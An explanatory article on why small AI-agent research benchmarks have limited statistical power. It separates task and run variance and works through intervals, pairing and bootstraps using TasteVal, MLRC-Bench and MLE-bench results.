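# Statistical Power of Small Machine Learning Research Task Suites

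## What a small task suite samples and where its error comes from

A machine learning research task suite is a set of research or engineering problems on which evaluators score AI agents, which are language models that write code, run experiments and act on the results with little human help. A task is one self-contained problem with a scoring rule, such as choosing training data to minimize a small language model's loss. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and the headline score is usually an average over tasks. AI developers use these scores to judge how far their systems could automate AI research, and forecasters use them in models of AI progress. Many suites have fewer than fifty tasks, and some have fewer than ten. Having so few tasks can limit a suite's statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists.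 A real improvement can then be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Why research suites are short

Research tasks take many hours to build and run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a suite of eight tasks that measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took about 30 hours to design and build. A run may use up to 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so running every task six times can take up to 1,920 processor-hours per model.

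Human attempts cost even more. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before attempting the tasks. The average human attempt cost $9,123, compared with $282 for a run by the best model. Twenty-four human attempts would therefore cost about $219,000, and a suite of sixteen tasks would cost twice as much.

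A suite can get human reference solutions without paying experts to attempt its tasks. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the code that accompanied a published paper, deletes the paper's contribution, and asks an agent to rebuild it. The deleted code serves as the human reference. This method produced 48 public tasks. But each run can last five hours, and running 12 agents once on every task takes 576 runs, so each agent attempted each task only once. *1GC-7RC* (2026) is smaller, with seven tasks that each take 40 to 120 minutes on one graphics card, and it leaves a larger number of repeated runs to future versions.

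An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more runs per task. These reduce different errors, and which error matters depends on what the score is meant to measure.

### Two targets for one score

Suppose an agent passes half of a ten-task suite. Running it on the same tasks many times would show how well it does on those ten. If the goal is to estimate how well it would do on the wider kind of work the tasks represent, a repeat of the study would need ten different tasks.

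*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The estimate can be the same for both, but the error bars differ because generalized accuracy also includes uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out.

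*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example of the difference between rerunning a benchmark and drawing new problems. If an agent always solves half the problems and never solves the others, every repeat of the evaluation gives exactly 50%, so the score on this benchmark has no sampling noise. A fresh draw of ten problems from the same source could still easily give 30% or 70%.

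Ye considers the fixed set of problems the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. When the problems stand in for a wider population of tasks, Ye considers that population the right target. Most of the claims that make research suites interesting are about the wider population, because people care more about whether agents can do research than about how they perform on eight particular exercises.

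### The two parts of the variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the error for the wider target by treating an evaluation's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population. Each task has an expected score x, the average the agent would reach over endless runs. The variance of x across the population is the between-task variance, B. A single run's score differs from x by chance, and the variance of that difference, averaged over tasks, is the run-to-run variance, W. For a pass-or-fail task with success probability p, the difference has variance p(1 − p).

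Now average k runs on one task. All k runs share the same x, so averaging does nothing to B, while the chance part shrinks to W/k. The average for one task thus has variance B + W/k. A suite mean averages n independent tasks, which divides the whole by n:

variance of the suite mean = B/n + W/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of the variance B/n + W/(nk), and it measures the typical distance between the suite mean and the value it estimates. Because k divides only W, more runs cannot bring the standard error below √(B/n). For the fixed set of tasks, the variance is just W/(nk).

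Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on five of ten tasks and 0.1 on the other five, and the wider population of tasks has the same even mix. The mean success probability is 0.5, and each task's probability differs from it by 0.4, so the between-task variance is B = 0.4² = 0.16. The run-to-run variance on every task is W = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Runs per task | Standard error, wider population | Standard error, these ten tasks |
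|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0.126 | 0 |

Increasing the total number of runs from ten to a hundred cuts the error for the wider population by less than a fifth. Sixteen tasks with one run each would give a slightly smaller error (0.125) than ten tasks with unlimited runs.

Treating the hundred runs as a hundred independent observations gives a standard error of 0.05, which is 2.6 times too small for the wider population of tasks and 1.7 times too large for the ten tasks themselves. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found both errors in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

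Repeated runs can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + W/B, which is 1.56 in the ten-task example. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. The gain is small because, on about 80% of problems, models passed either all five runs or none. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an even sharper split for GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop computer tasks. Over five runs, the model earned full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six.

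These are not research tasks, and the balance between B and W could differ on a suite where agents succeed about half the time on most tasks. Repetition can remove up to two thirds of the variance in one of Miller's examples, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *TasteVal* offers more direct evidence about research work. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated their uncertainty with a two-level bootstrap. They drew tasks at random with replacement from the eight, then drew runs within each task, recomputed the result and repeated this 1,000 times. Scores on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, and they report that most of the uncertainty came from resampling tasks. Their best model reached the expert baseline's scores with 2.3 times less computation, but even with six runs per task, the 95% interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

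Repeated runs are still useful because an evaluator with one run per task cannot separate B from W. A failure may mean that the task is too hard or that the attempt was unlucky. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough to estimate both. They also calculate that, on their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, as a research task with paid human attempts usually will. But more runs per task cannot replace more tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) has 52 runs per pairing on a single task, which show in detail how outcomes on that task vary but, with n = 1, provide no estimate of B.

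### Intervals, power and pairing

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. With many tasks, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. In the ten-task example, this rule gives an interval from 0.19 to 0.81 with one run per task, and from 0.25 to 0.75 with ten runs per task. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because suites this small need small-sample methods.

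A suite of 48 tasks is better but still imprecise. In *FrontierCS 2* the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval from 44% to 72%. Mang and colleagues computed 90% bootstrap intervals over the tasks for a related capability index, and note that these intervals separate only agents whose scores are far apart.

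The standard error also determines a comparison's power, which is the probability that it will detect a true improvement of a given size. An evaluator can therefore estimate, before running a comparison, how large an improvement it is likely to detect. At the usual 5% level, an observed difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference. To exceed that threshold in 80% of repetitions, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or about 2.8 standard errors in total. A comparison with a standard error of 5 points would therefore detect a 14-point gain about 80% of the time, but would often miss a 7-point gain.

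*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that about 9 runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point gain, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point gain. These figures account only for run-to-run noise on a fixed set of tasks, so they do not show that 9 runs would establish a 2-point gain on tasks outside the set.

The easiest way to gain power is a paired comparison, which tests two agents, or an agent and a person, on the same tasks and takes the difference on each one. If both find the same tasks hard, much of the between-task variance cancels. If two agents had the same success probability as each other on every task in the ten-task example, testing them on separate draws of ten tasks would give their difference a standard error of 0.224 with one run per task and 0.184 with ten. Testing them on the same ten tasks would reduce it to 0.134 with one run and 0.042 with ten, and further runs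 would bring it towards zero.

Real agents differ in which tasks they find hard, so the cancellation is only partial. For the wider population of tasks, the variance of the task-by-task differences replaces B, and more runs cannot remove it either. If two agents' expected scores vary equally across tasks and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the between-task part of the variance.

Testing two setups on the same research tasks can make the estimate of their ratio much more precise. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 4.8 when it only designed experiments for a separate coding agent with Opus 4.8 when it did everything itself. The compute multipliers were 0.84 (95% interval 0.45 to 1.78) and 0.80 (0.38 to 1.80), respectively. If these estimates were independent, the upper end of the interval on their ratio would be roughly eight times the lower end. Because both setups faced the same eight tasks,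 the interval ran only from 0.69 to 1.67, a factor of 2.4.

A paired analysis has to use the task as its unit of analysis. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages the three runs for each task and setup, then takes the differences between setups and computes the standard error from the number of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) does the same with five tasks and three repeats, which gives five paired observations rather than fifteen.

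Pairing also requires results for each task, which developers do not always publish. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Only the total scores were public, so the test had to be unpaired, and three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A paired test might have found some of those gaps significant.

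### Task families

The formula B/n + W/(nk) treats the n tasks as independent draws, but tasks often come in families, such as several problems from one codebase or variations on one dataset. An agent that does well on one task in a family will probably do well on the others, so the family provides less information than the same number of independent tasks.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. It starts from the square of the ordinary standard error and adds, for every pair of tasks in the same family, the product of their deviations from the overall mean. When tasks in a family tend to fall on the same side of the mean, these products tend to be positive and the standard error grows. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which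 repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

The design effect, a rule from survey sampling, expresses the loss more simply. If each family has m tasks and scores within a family correlate at ρ, the variance of the mean score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a suite of twenty tasks in five families of four has a design effect of 2.5, so its mean score is only as precise as one from eight independent tasks.

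The strength of the correlation depends on the material. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 school mathematics problems at a time from a collection that generates many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Software tasks cluster much less. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 code repositories, the repository accounted for a median of 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

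Clustered standard errors and bootstraps that resample whole families estimate the variation between families from the suite itself, and a suite with few families contains little information about it. Qiu tested this on SWE-bench with nominal 95% intervals from a repository-level bootstrap. The intervals covered the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two, and never with one. Estimating ρ from other systems' earlier results on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval accordingly, brought coverage back to 94–95% on the designs with few repositories, but a new research suite seldom has earlier results to use.

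### Tasks chosen by hand

Everything above about the wider population assumes a random draw of tasks, or at least of families, but people choose research tasks rather than drawing them at random. Zhou and colleagues concede this about their own benchmark, which uses the 100 most recent eligible problems, and call the population reading an idealisation.

Research suites are further from a random sample than that. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that allow scores far above expert performance and on which experts could make substantial progress with a single processor, and they designed the scoring to be fast and low-noise. They say these choices make the tasks unrepresentative, and they list this among the reasons their results may overstate what agents can do in frontier research.

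Sometimes the selection rule depends on the quantity under study. *ComputeWise* (2026), which measures how AI research agents waste computing time, screened 28 realistic task designs and kept nine, requiring that at least two models show a set level of waste on each. The paper states that the frequency of waste on those nine tasks does not estimate its frequency in research. Adding more tasks that pass the same filter would shrink B/n but would not reduce this selection bias, and error bars would not account for it.

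An interval for a fixed set of tasks does not require the tasks to be a random sample, because it measures only the chance variation between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* takes this approach and limits its conclusion to its five tasks. The wider interval, which also treats the tasks as a sample, is better read as how much the score would plausibly change if the same people wrote another suite of the same size to the same criteria. For *TasteVal*, that suite would contain other single-processor problems with fast and clean scoring. For AI research at large, the interval is better read as a lower limit on the uncertainty, and readers must add some allowance for how the tasks were chosen.

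Evaluators can get a sense of the size of that allowance by changing a criterion. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their tasks so that the model no longer saw how its work would be scored, which is closer to ordinary research. The compute multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their former values, so this one design choice may have changed the result by a factor of two or more. But four tasks are too few to confirm the effect, and the paired 95% intervals (19% to 104% and 13% to 110%) both include no change.

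## Research competitions: intervals from a handful of tasks

MLRC-Bench is a suite of seven tasks, each based on a past competition at a machine learning conference. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) chose competitions that call for new methods rather than routine engineering. The tasks include merging several language models into one, making a model forget part of its training data, and predicting rainfall from satellite images. The agent starts from working code with a baseline method, and on most tasks it has five hours and 50 steps to find a better one.

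The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry that the agent closes:

score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human entry − baseline)

A score of 0 matches the baseline and 100 matches the best human entry. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, with no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent eight times on each task and reported its best attempt. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini-exp-1206, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry.

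The table shows the scores of five models that used the same scaffold, the software that lets a model edit files and run code. The last row gives a 95% interval calculated from the seven scores in each column.

| Task | Gemini-exp-1206 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating actions in video | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Merging language models | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
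| Learning from few examples | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Recommending products | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Predicting rainfall | 43.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 14.6 |
| Machine unlearning | 5.6 | 6.2 | −18.0 | 3.6 | −94.7 |
| Recovering backdoor triggers | 12.9 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 39.9 |
| Mean | 9.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.2 | −5.2 |
| 95% interval | −5.2 to 23.8 | −5.2 to 17.7 | −13.5 to 24.3 | −4.9 to 13.3 | −44.1 to 33.8 |

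All five intervals include zero, so none of these results shows that an agent would beat the baseline on average across other competitions chosen in the same way. The models are also old. Zhang and colleagues planned to keep adding competitions, but Stanford AIMS Lab's page of *MLRC-Bench* results lists only seven agents and seven tasks.

### How far one task moves the mean

Gemini's seven scores total 65.1 points, 43.1 of which come from rainfall prediction. Without that task, Gemini's mean falls from 9.3 to 3.7. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online. If so, a high score on the task that contributes most to the headline result may be weak evidence that agents can invent new methods.

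Claude is last in the table because it scored −94.7 on machine unlearning. Without that task, its mean would be 9.7, just behind Gemini's 9.9.

The ranking also depends on how improvement is measured. Zhang and colleagues report each agent's percentage improvement over the baseline too, and by that measure Claude comes first with an average of 31.9%, ahead of Gemini with 25.0%. Dividing by the human gap changes how much each task counts. The best human entry improved on the baseline by 62% in machine unlearning and by 621% in backdoor recovery, so a given percentage change counts ten times as much in unlearning, where Claude failed, as in backdoor recovery, where it did best.

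Inspect Evals' *MLRC-Bench*, an independent implementation of the suite in a public collection of AI tests, leaves out rainfall prediction, the most influential task, because the dataset was no longer available. Without that task, the average of GPT-4o's original scores falls from 5.4 to −1.6. The new implementation gives a similar average of about −1, but the individual scores differ widely. Backdoor recovery went from 10.4 to −0.3, and machine unlearning from −18.0 to −3.4. Some of this may be because the new version scores the last method the agent tried instead of the one that did best in development.

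### The t interval

Gemini's seven scores have a standard deviation of 15.7, so the standard error of their mean is 15.7/√7 = 5.9. This already includes the variance between tasks and the variance from luck within each task, because both spread out the scores.

The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes many tasks. With seven, the standard deviation is a rough estimate and may be far too small by chance. Student's t distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier that depends on the number of tasks: 2.78 for five, 2.45 for seven, 2.26 for ten and 2.05 for thirty. Gemini's interval, which runs from −2.3 to 20.9 with the usual multiplier, widens to −5.2 to 23.8. If task scores followed a normal distribution, intervals using 1.96 with seven tasks would contain the true mean only 90% of the time, rather than 95%.

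The t interval is exact only for normally distributed scores, and a set of seven scores in which one makes up two thirds of the total looks far from normal. The intervals in the table are therefore rough, and their true coverage may be below 95%.

They also apply to the best of eight attempts rather than a typical one. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs. Inspect Evals notes that some of the original successes may have come from a single lucky trial.

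Using the t multiplier can change whether a difference is significant. Gemini beat o3-mini by 5.1 points on average. Pairing their scores by task reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.0 to 2.4. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval runs from 0.4 to 9.8 and the difference looks significant. With the t multiplier of 2.45, it runs from −0.8 to 11.0 and the difference is not significant (p = 0.08). Gemini's leads over the other three models are not significant either.

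A finding of no improvement is just as uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from the best human entries and research papers, its mean score fell from 5.4 to 3.5, and they concluded that extra ideas do not consistently help. But the paired interval for the effect of human ideas runs from −18 to 14 points, so the suite could fail to detect a benefit larger than Gemini's average score.

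### Counting wins

The sign test counts only which agent wins each task, so it needs no assumptions about the distribution of scores. If two agents are equally good, each has a 1/2 chance of winning any task. The chance that the same agent wins all seven tasks is 2 × (1/2)⁷, which gives p = 0.016. If one agent wins six and loses one, p rises to 0.125. With five tasks, winning all of them gives p = 0.0625, so no result on a five-task suite can pass a two-sided sign test at the usual 5% level.

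The count excludes tasks on which the agents tie. Gemini beat o3-mini on five tasks, lost one and tied one, for p = 0.22. Against Claude, Gemini won three, lost three and tied one, although its mean was 14.5 points higher.

Ignoring the size of each win keeps a score like −94.7 from dominating the result, but it discards information. The same method can give an interval for the median score. With seven tasks, the only such interval that reaches 95% confidence runs from the lowest score to the highest. Gemini's median is 5.0, with an interval from −1.1 to 43.1.

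### Counting successes

Zhang and colleagues also sort results into levels, and they count an agent as near human level if it closes at least half the gap to the best human entry. No agent reached this level on any task, although GPT-4o came close with 47.5 on rainfall.

If an agent's true success rate across similar competitions is p, the chance that it fails all seven independent tasks is (1 − p)⁷. This chance falls to 2.5% when p is 41%, so the exact 95% interval for the success rate of an agent that fails all seven runs from 0% to 41%.

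Their threshold for a notable gain is lower, at 5% of the gap, and Gemini passed it on three tasks. The table compares four ways to calculate a 95% interval for the success rate.

| Method | 0 successes in 7 | 3 successes in 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 6% to 80% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0% to 41% | 10% to 82% |
| Wilson | 0% to 35% | 16% to 75% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0% to 37% | 16% to 76% |

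The normal approximation estimates the standard error from the observed success rate. When that rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval has no width and implies complete certainty. The Clopper-Pearson interval keeps every success rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error at each candidate rate, so it still has width when the observed rate is zero. The last row uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution over success rates and updates it with the results.

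### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on simulated evaluations. The CLT (central limit theorem) justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Across these 80,000 evaluations, they counted how often each method's interval contained the true success rate. They repeated the experiment five times.

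Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Exact calculation for the same design gives coverage of about 77% for ten questions, 71% for seven and 50% for three. Coverage is this low mainly because the interval has zero width when all tasks pass or all fail. When true rates are spread evenly, every number of successes from 0 to 7 is equally likely, so this happens in a quarter of seven-task evaluations.

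The problem also appears in real results. Bowyer and colleagues calculated normal-approximation intervals for a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to their stated coverage at every sample size. Clopper-Pearson intervals never fall below their stated coverage, but they were wider than necessary. When two models were tested on the same few questions, all the non-Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried had coverage far below the stated level. The t interval did not work well for pass-or-fail results. When two models were compared on separate questions, it covered the true value more often than the normal interval did, but with few questions it was more than 100 percentage points wide.

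Interval coverage was worse when tasks were grouped into families. Intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors also had poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with an explicit term for the families reached nominal coverage at every sample size.

The design favours the Bayesian method because the simulated success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals for a single model were then too wide, especially with few questions. But their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals, and for a small suite an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

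### Why a bootstrap is too narrow

Bootstrap intervals had poor coverage in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, much as the normal intervals did, even though a bootstrap needs no formula for the distribution of scores. Here a bootstrap resamples the seven tasks, and the middle 95% of the recalculated means form the interval.

With seven tasks, the bootstrap interval is about 26% narrower than the t interval when the resampled means are roughly normal, for two reasons. First, the bootstrap treats the observed scores as the whole population, but their spread around their own mean is on average smaller than the population's spread around the true mean. With n tasks, this multiplies the standard error by √((n − 1)/n), a 7% reduction for seven tasks. Second, the bootstrap doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation, which the t multiplier does. If the scores themselves are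 also normal, the bootstrap interval covers the true mean about 88% of the time.

Skewed scores add a further problem, because the bootstrap can only redraw the observed scores. If Gemini's true average depends on rare competitions where it does extremely well or badly, and none of these is among the seven, no resample will include one. Gemini's bootstrap interval runs from about 1 to 21. This excludes zero, which would suggest that the agent beats the baseline on average, but the t interval does not support that conclusion.

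### What a prior adds

The prior in a Bayesian analysis visibly affects the result when there are few tasks. For a success rate, the usual prior is a beta distribution, which works like a set of imaginary earlier results. The uniform prior adds one success and one failure to the data, so after no successes in seven tasks, the estimated rate is 1/9, or 11%, rather than zero. The two imaginary results make up 22% of the total with seven tasks but only 2% with a hundred.

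A stronger prior makes the interval narrower. Suppose an evaluator expects near-human results to be rare and chooses a prior with a mean of 10%, equivalent to having already seen one success and nine failures, rather than a uniform prior, which is equivalent to one of each. With no successes in seven tasks, the upper limit is then 21% instead of 37%. The extra precision comes entirely from the evaluator's belief, because the evidence from the suite is the same. Using that belief may be reasonable if it rests on results from similar tasks. Otherwise, readers should see how much the answer changes under a uniform prior.

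Hierarchical models get some of this information from the data. They estimate the abilities of several agents and the difficulties of the tasks together, so results from one agent help to interpret another's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed one such framework, HiBayES, for evaluations with little data. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) adds a term for variation between repeated evaluations, which is often larger than simple pass-or-fail sampling predicts, especially for agents. These models use the available results more efficiently, but seven tasks still provide only seven examples of how research tasks differ.

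### Small suites in 2026

Newer suites of similar size have the same limits. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) has five tasks, each built from a published paper by removing its method and asking an agent to devise its own. An agent using GPT-5 improved on the baseline in one of 15 evaluations. If these were independent, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would be 0.2% to 32%. But they cover only five tasks, and the agent succeeded on one of them, so the interval for the share of similar tasks on which it would succeed at least once is 0.5% to 72%. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, but sub-tasks from the same paper are related, so they cannot count as 39 independent tests.

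In its one success, the agent also beat the solution from a paper that a leading conference had selected for special attention. One success is enough to show that such a result is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires a large suite.

Small differences between agents are still hard to establish with 18 tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares the agent AIDE-human with six others on FML-Bench, a suite of 18 machine learning research tasks. AIDE-human scored highest, but the paper notes that the margins between the leading agents were small relative to the standard error. The error bars show one standard error across three repeats of the suite. With only three values, the t multiplier is 4.30, so 95% intervals would be more than four times as wide as the bars and would still leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For a significant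 difference, a sign test would require one agent to win at least 14 of the 18 tasks (p = 0.03).

With more tasks, a large enough difference can be statistically significant. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold raised GPT-5's rate of improving on published results from 9.4% to 33.9% across 48 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of this difference is at most about 8.8 points, regardless of the correlation between the two sets of results. The difference of 24.5 points is 2.8 times this maximum, which gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 42 points. With the same success rates on seven tasks, the maximum standard error would be 23 points, almost as large as the difference.

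## MLE-bench: repeated runs and the choice of tasks

MLE-bench has 75 tasks, and researchers have run some agents on all of them 20 times or more. These results show how much of a score's error comes from chance within runs and how much from the choice of tasks.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The tasks include predicting taxi fares in New York, identifying skin cancers in photographs and detecting ink on ancient scrolls. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions, removed those that Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand for relevance to modern machine learning and for grading they could reproduce. The agent gets the data, a description and one graphics card, and has 24 hours to submit its predictions.

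A run succeeds if its predictions would have won a medal on the competition's original leaderboard. A bronze medal required finishing in the top 10% in competitions with at least 1,000 teams, in the top 100 in those with 250 to 999 teams, and in the top 40% in smaller ones. The headline score is the percentage of runs that win any medal.

Chan and colleagues also sorted the tasks by complexity. They rated 22 as low complexity, estimating that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution to each in under two hours, not counting training time. Many researchers use only this subset because it is much cheaper to run. Winning one more competition in every run adds 1.3 points to the score on the full suite and 4.5 points on the subset.

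### What the error bar leaves out

In their code repository, *MLE-Bench*, Chan and colleagues ask evaluators to run an agent at least three times on every task and report the mean medal rate ± one standard error. Each pass through the suite, or seed, counts as one observation, so three passes give three medal rates, and the standard error reflects how much those rates differ.

All three passes use the same 75 competitions, so a selection that happens to suit the agent would raise all three rates together without changing the width of the error bar. In the earlier notation, with n tasks and k runs on each, the error bar estimates √(W/(nk)), which includes the run-to-run variance W but not the between-task variance B.

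Three passes also give a poor estimate of W. If medal rates are normally distributed across passes, the estimated standard error will fall between 0.16 and 1.92 times its true value 95% of the time. Results for each task would give a much better estimate. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated 100 pass-or-fail questions with five runs on each. The variance estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate calculated question by question.

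The best agent in the 2024 paper combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold that writes a solution, tests it and keeps revising the best version. Over 16 runs per task, it won medals in 16.9% of runs, with a published standard error of 1.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of ±2.2 points. An estimate from one run on each of 75 randomly drawn competitions would have a standard error of √(0.169 × 0.831/75), or 4.3 points, and a 95% interval of about ±8.5 points.

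The narrow interval applies to repeated evaluations on the same 75 competitions. The wide interval, from 8% to 25%, applies to the agent's medal rate across all competitions that would pass the same screening. The wide interval therefore applies to a claim that o1-preview could win medals in about a sixth of such competitions.

The binomial formula gives the published 1.1 for 16 × 75 = 1,200 independent runs, but it overstates the error for a fixed set of tasks. The repository calculates the error from the spread between passes and lists the same agent at 17.12 ± 0.61. The ±8.5 is somewhat too wide for the 2024 experiment because Chan and colleagues ran each task 16 times, which removes most of the run-to-run variance.

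### Separating the two variances

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports the medal rate on every task for an agent called AIRA-greedy. The agent used OpenAI's o3 and attempted each of the 75 competitions 20 times. It never won a medal on 31 competitions, always won one on five, and had mixed results on the other 39.

These rates give a run-to-run variance of W = 0.089 and a between-task variance of B = 0.129. The table shows the resulting standard error of the agent's overall medal rate, 31.6%, for different numbers of runs.

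| Runs per task | Standard error, these 75 tasks | Standard error, similar competitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 5.4 points |
| 3 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 0.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.1 points |

Toledo and colleagues reported a standard error of 0.8 points, which matches the standard error for the average score on these 75 tasks. The standard error for the average score on similar competitions is five times as large, giving a 95% interval of 23% to 40%. If o1-preview's variance divided between runs and tasks in the same proportions, the corresponding 95% interval for its score of 16.9% would be about ±6.7 points.

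Unlimited runs would reduce the variance by a factor of 1.69 on MLE-bench, compared with a median of 1.34 on the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues studied. Most of that benefit comes from the first few runs. Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per task and prefer ten runs on the 22-task subset to three on the full suite, because this makes the results for individual competitions more reliable. But that choice would raise the standard error of the average over similar competitions from 4.6 points to about 8.2.

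### A gain of less than two competitions

Toledo and colleagues studied what limits agents like AIDE by dividing them into two parts, operators and a search policy. The operators are the instructions that make the language model draft, debug or improve a solution, and the search policy determines which earlier solution the agent works on next. AIDE's policy is greedy, so the agent normally continues from the best-scoring solution so far. Monte Carlo tree search, one of the alternatives they tried, sometimes returns to less promising solutions because they might lead to better ones.

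Their main claim is that the best combination of operators and search policy raised the medal rate on the 22-task subset from 39.6% to 47.7%. That 8.1-point difference equals 1.8 of the 22 competitions. They ran each task 20 times with DeepSeek R1 and 10 times with o3, and the 47.7% appears to come from AIRA-greedy with o3.

Toledo and colleagues compute their 95% intervals with a stratified bootstrap. The standard form of this method treats each task as a separate stratum. For a task with ten runs, it draws ten results at random with replacement from those ten. It does the same for every other task, then recalculates the overall medal rate. Every resample contains all 22 tasks exactly once, so the interval reflects only run-to-run variance. They do not specify what they resampled, but if they followed the standard method, their intervals apply only to these 22 competitions.

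The method came to AI agents from reinforcement learning, where Agarwal and colleagues recommended it in *Deep reinforcement learning at the edge of the statistical precipice* (2021). Researchers in that field often train an agent only a few times on each game in a standard set. Resampling runs within each game uses all the runs together and prevents a resample from containing too many easy games. This suits questions about the standard set itself. The two-level bootstrap that Jaffe and Sherburn used for *TasteVal* also resamples the tasks, so it can support claims about tasks beyond those tested.

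On the 22 tasks themselves, the improvement is probably real. AIRA-greedy's published rates on this subset give W = 0.12. If both agents varied this much and had ten runs per task, the standard error of their difference would be 3.3 points, and the 95% interval would be about 2 to 15 points.

For similar competitions, whether the gain is significant also depends on how evenly it was spread across tasks. With the t multiplier for 22 tasks, an 8.1-point gain is significant only if the true gains on individual tasks have a standard deviation below about 10 points. Gains that even would be unusual, since a change to an agent's instructions can turn frequent failure into frequent success on one task and do nothing on another.

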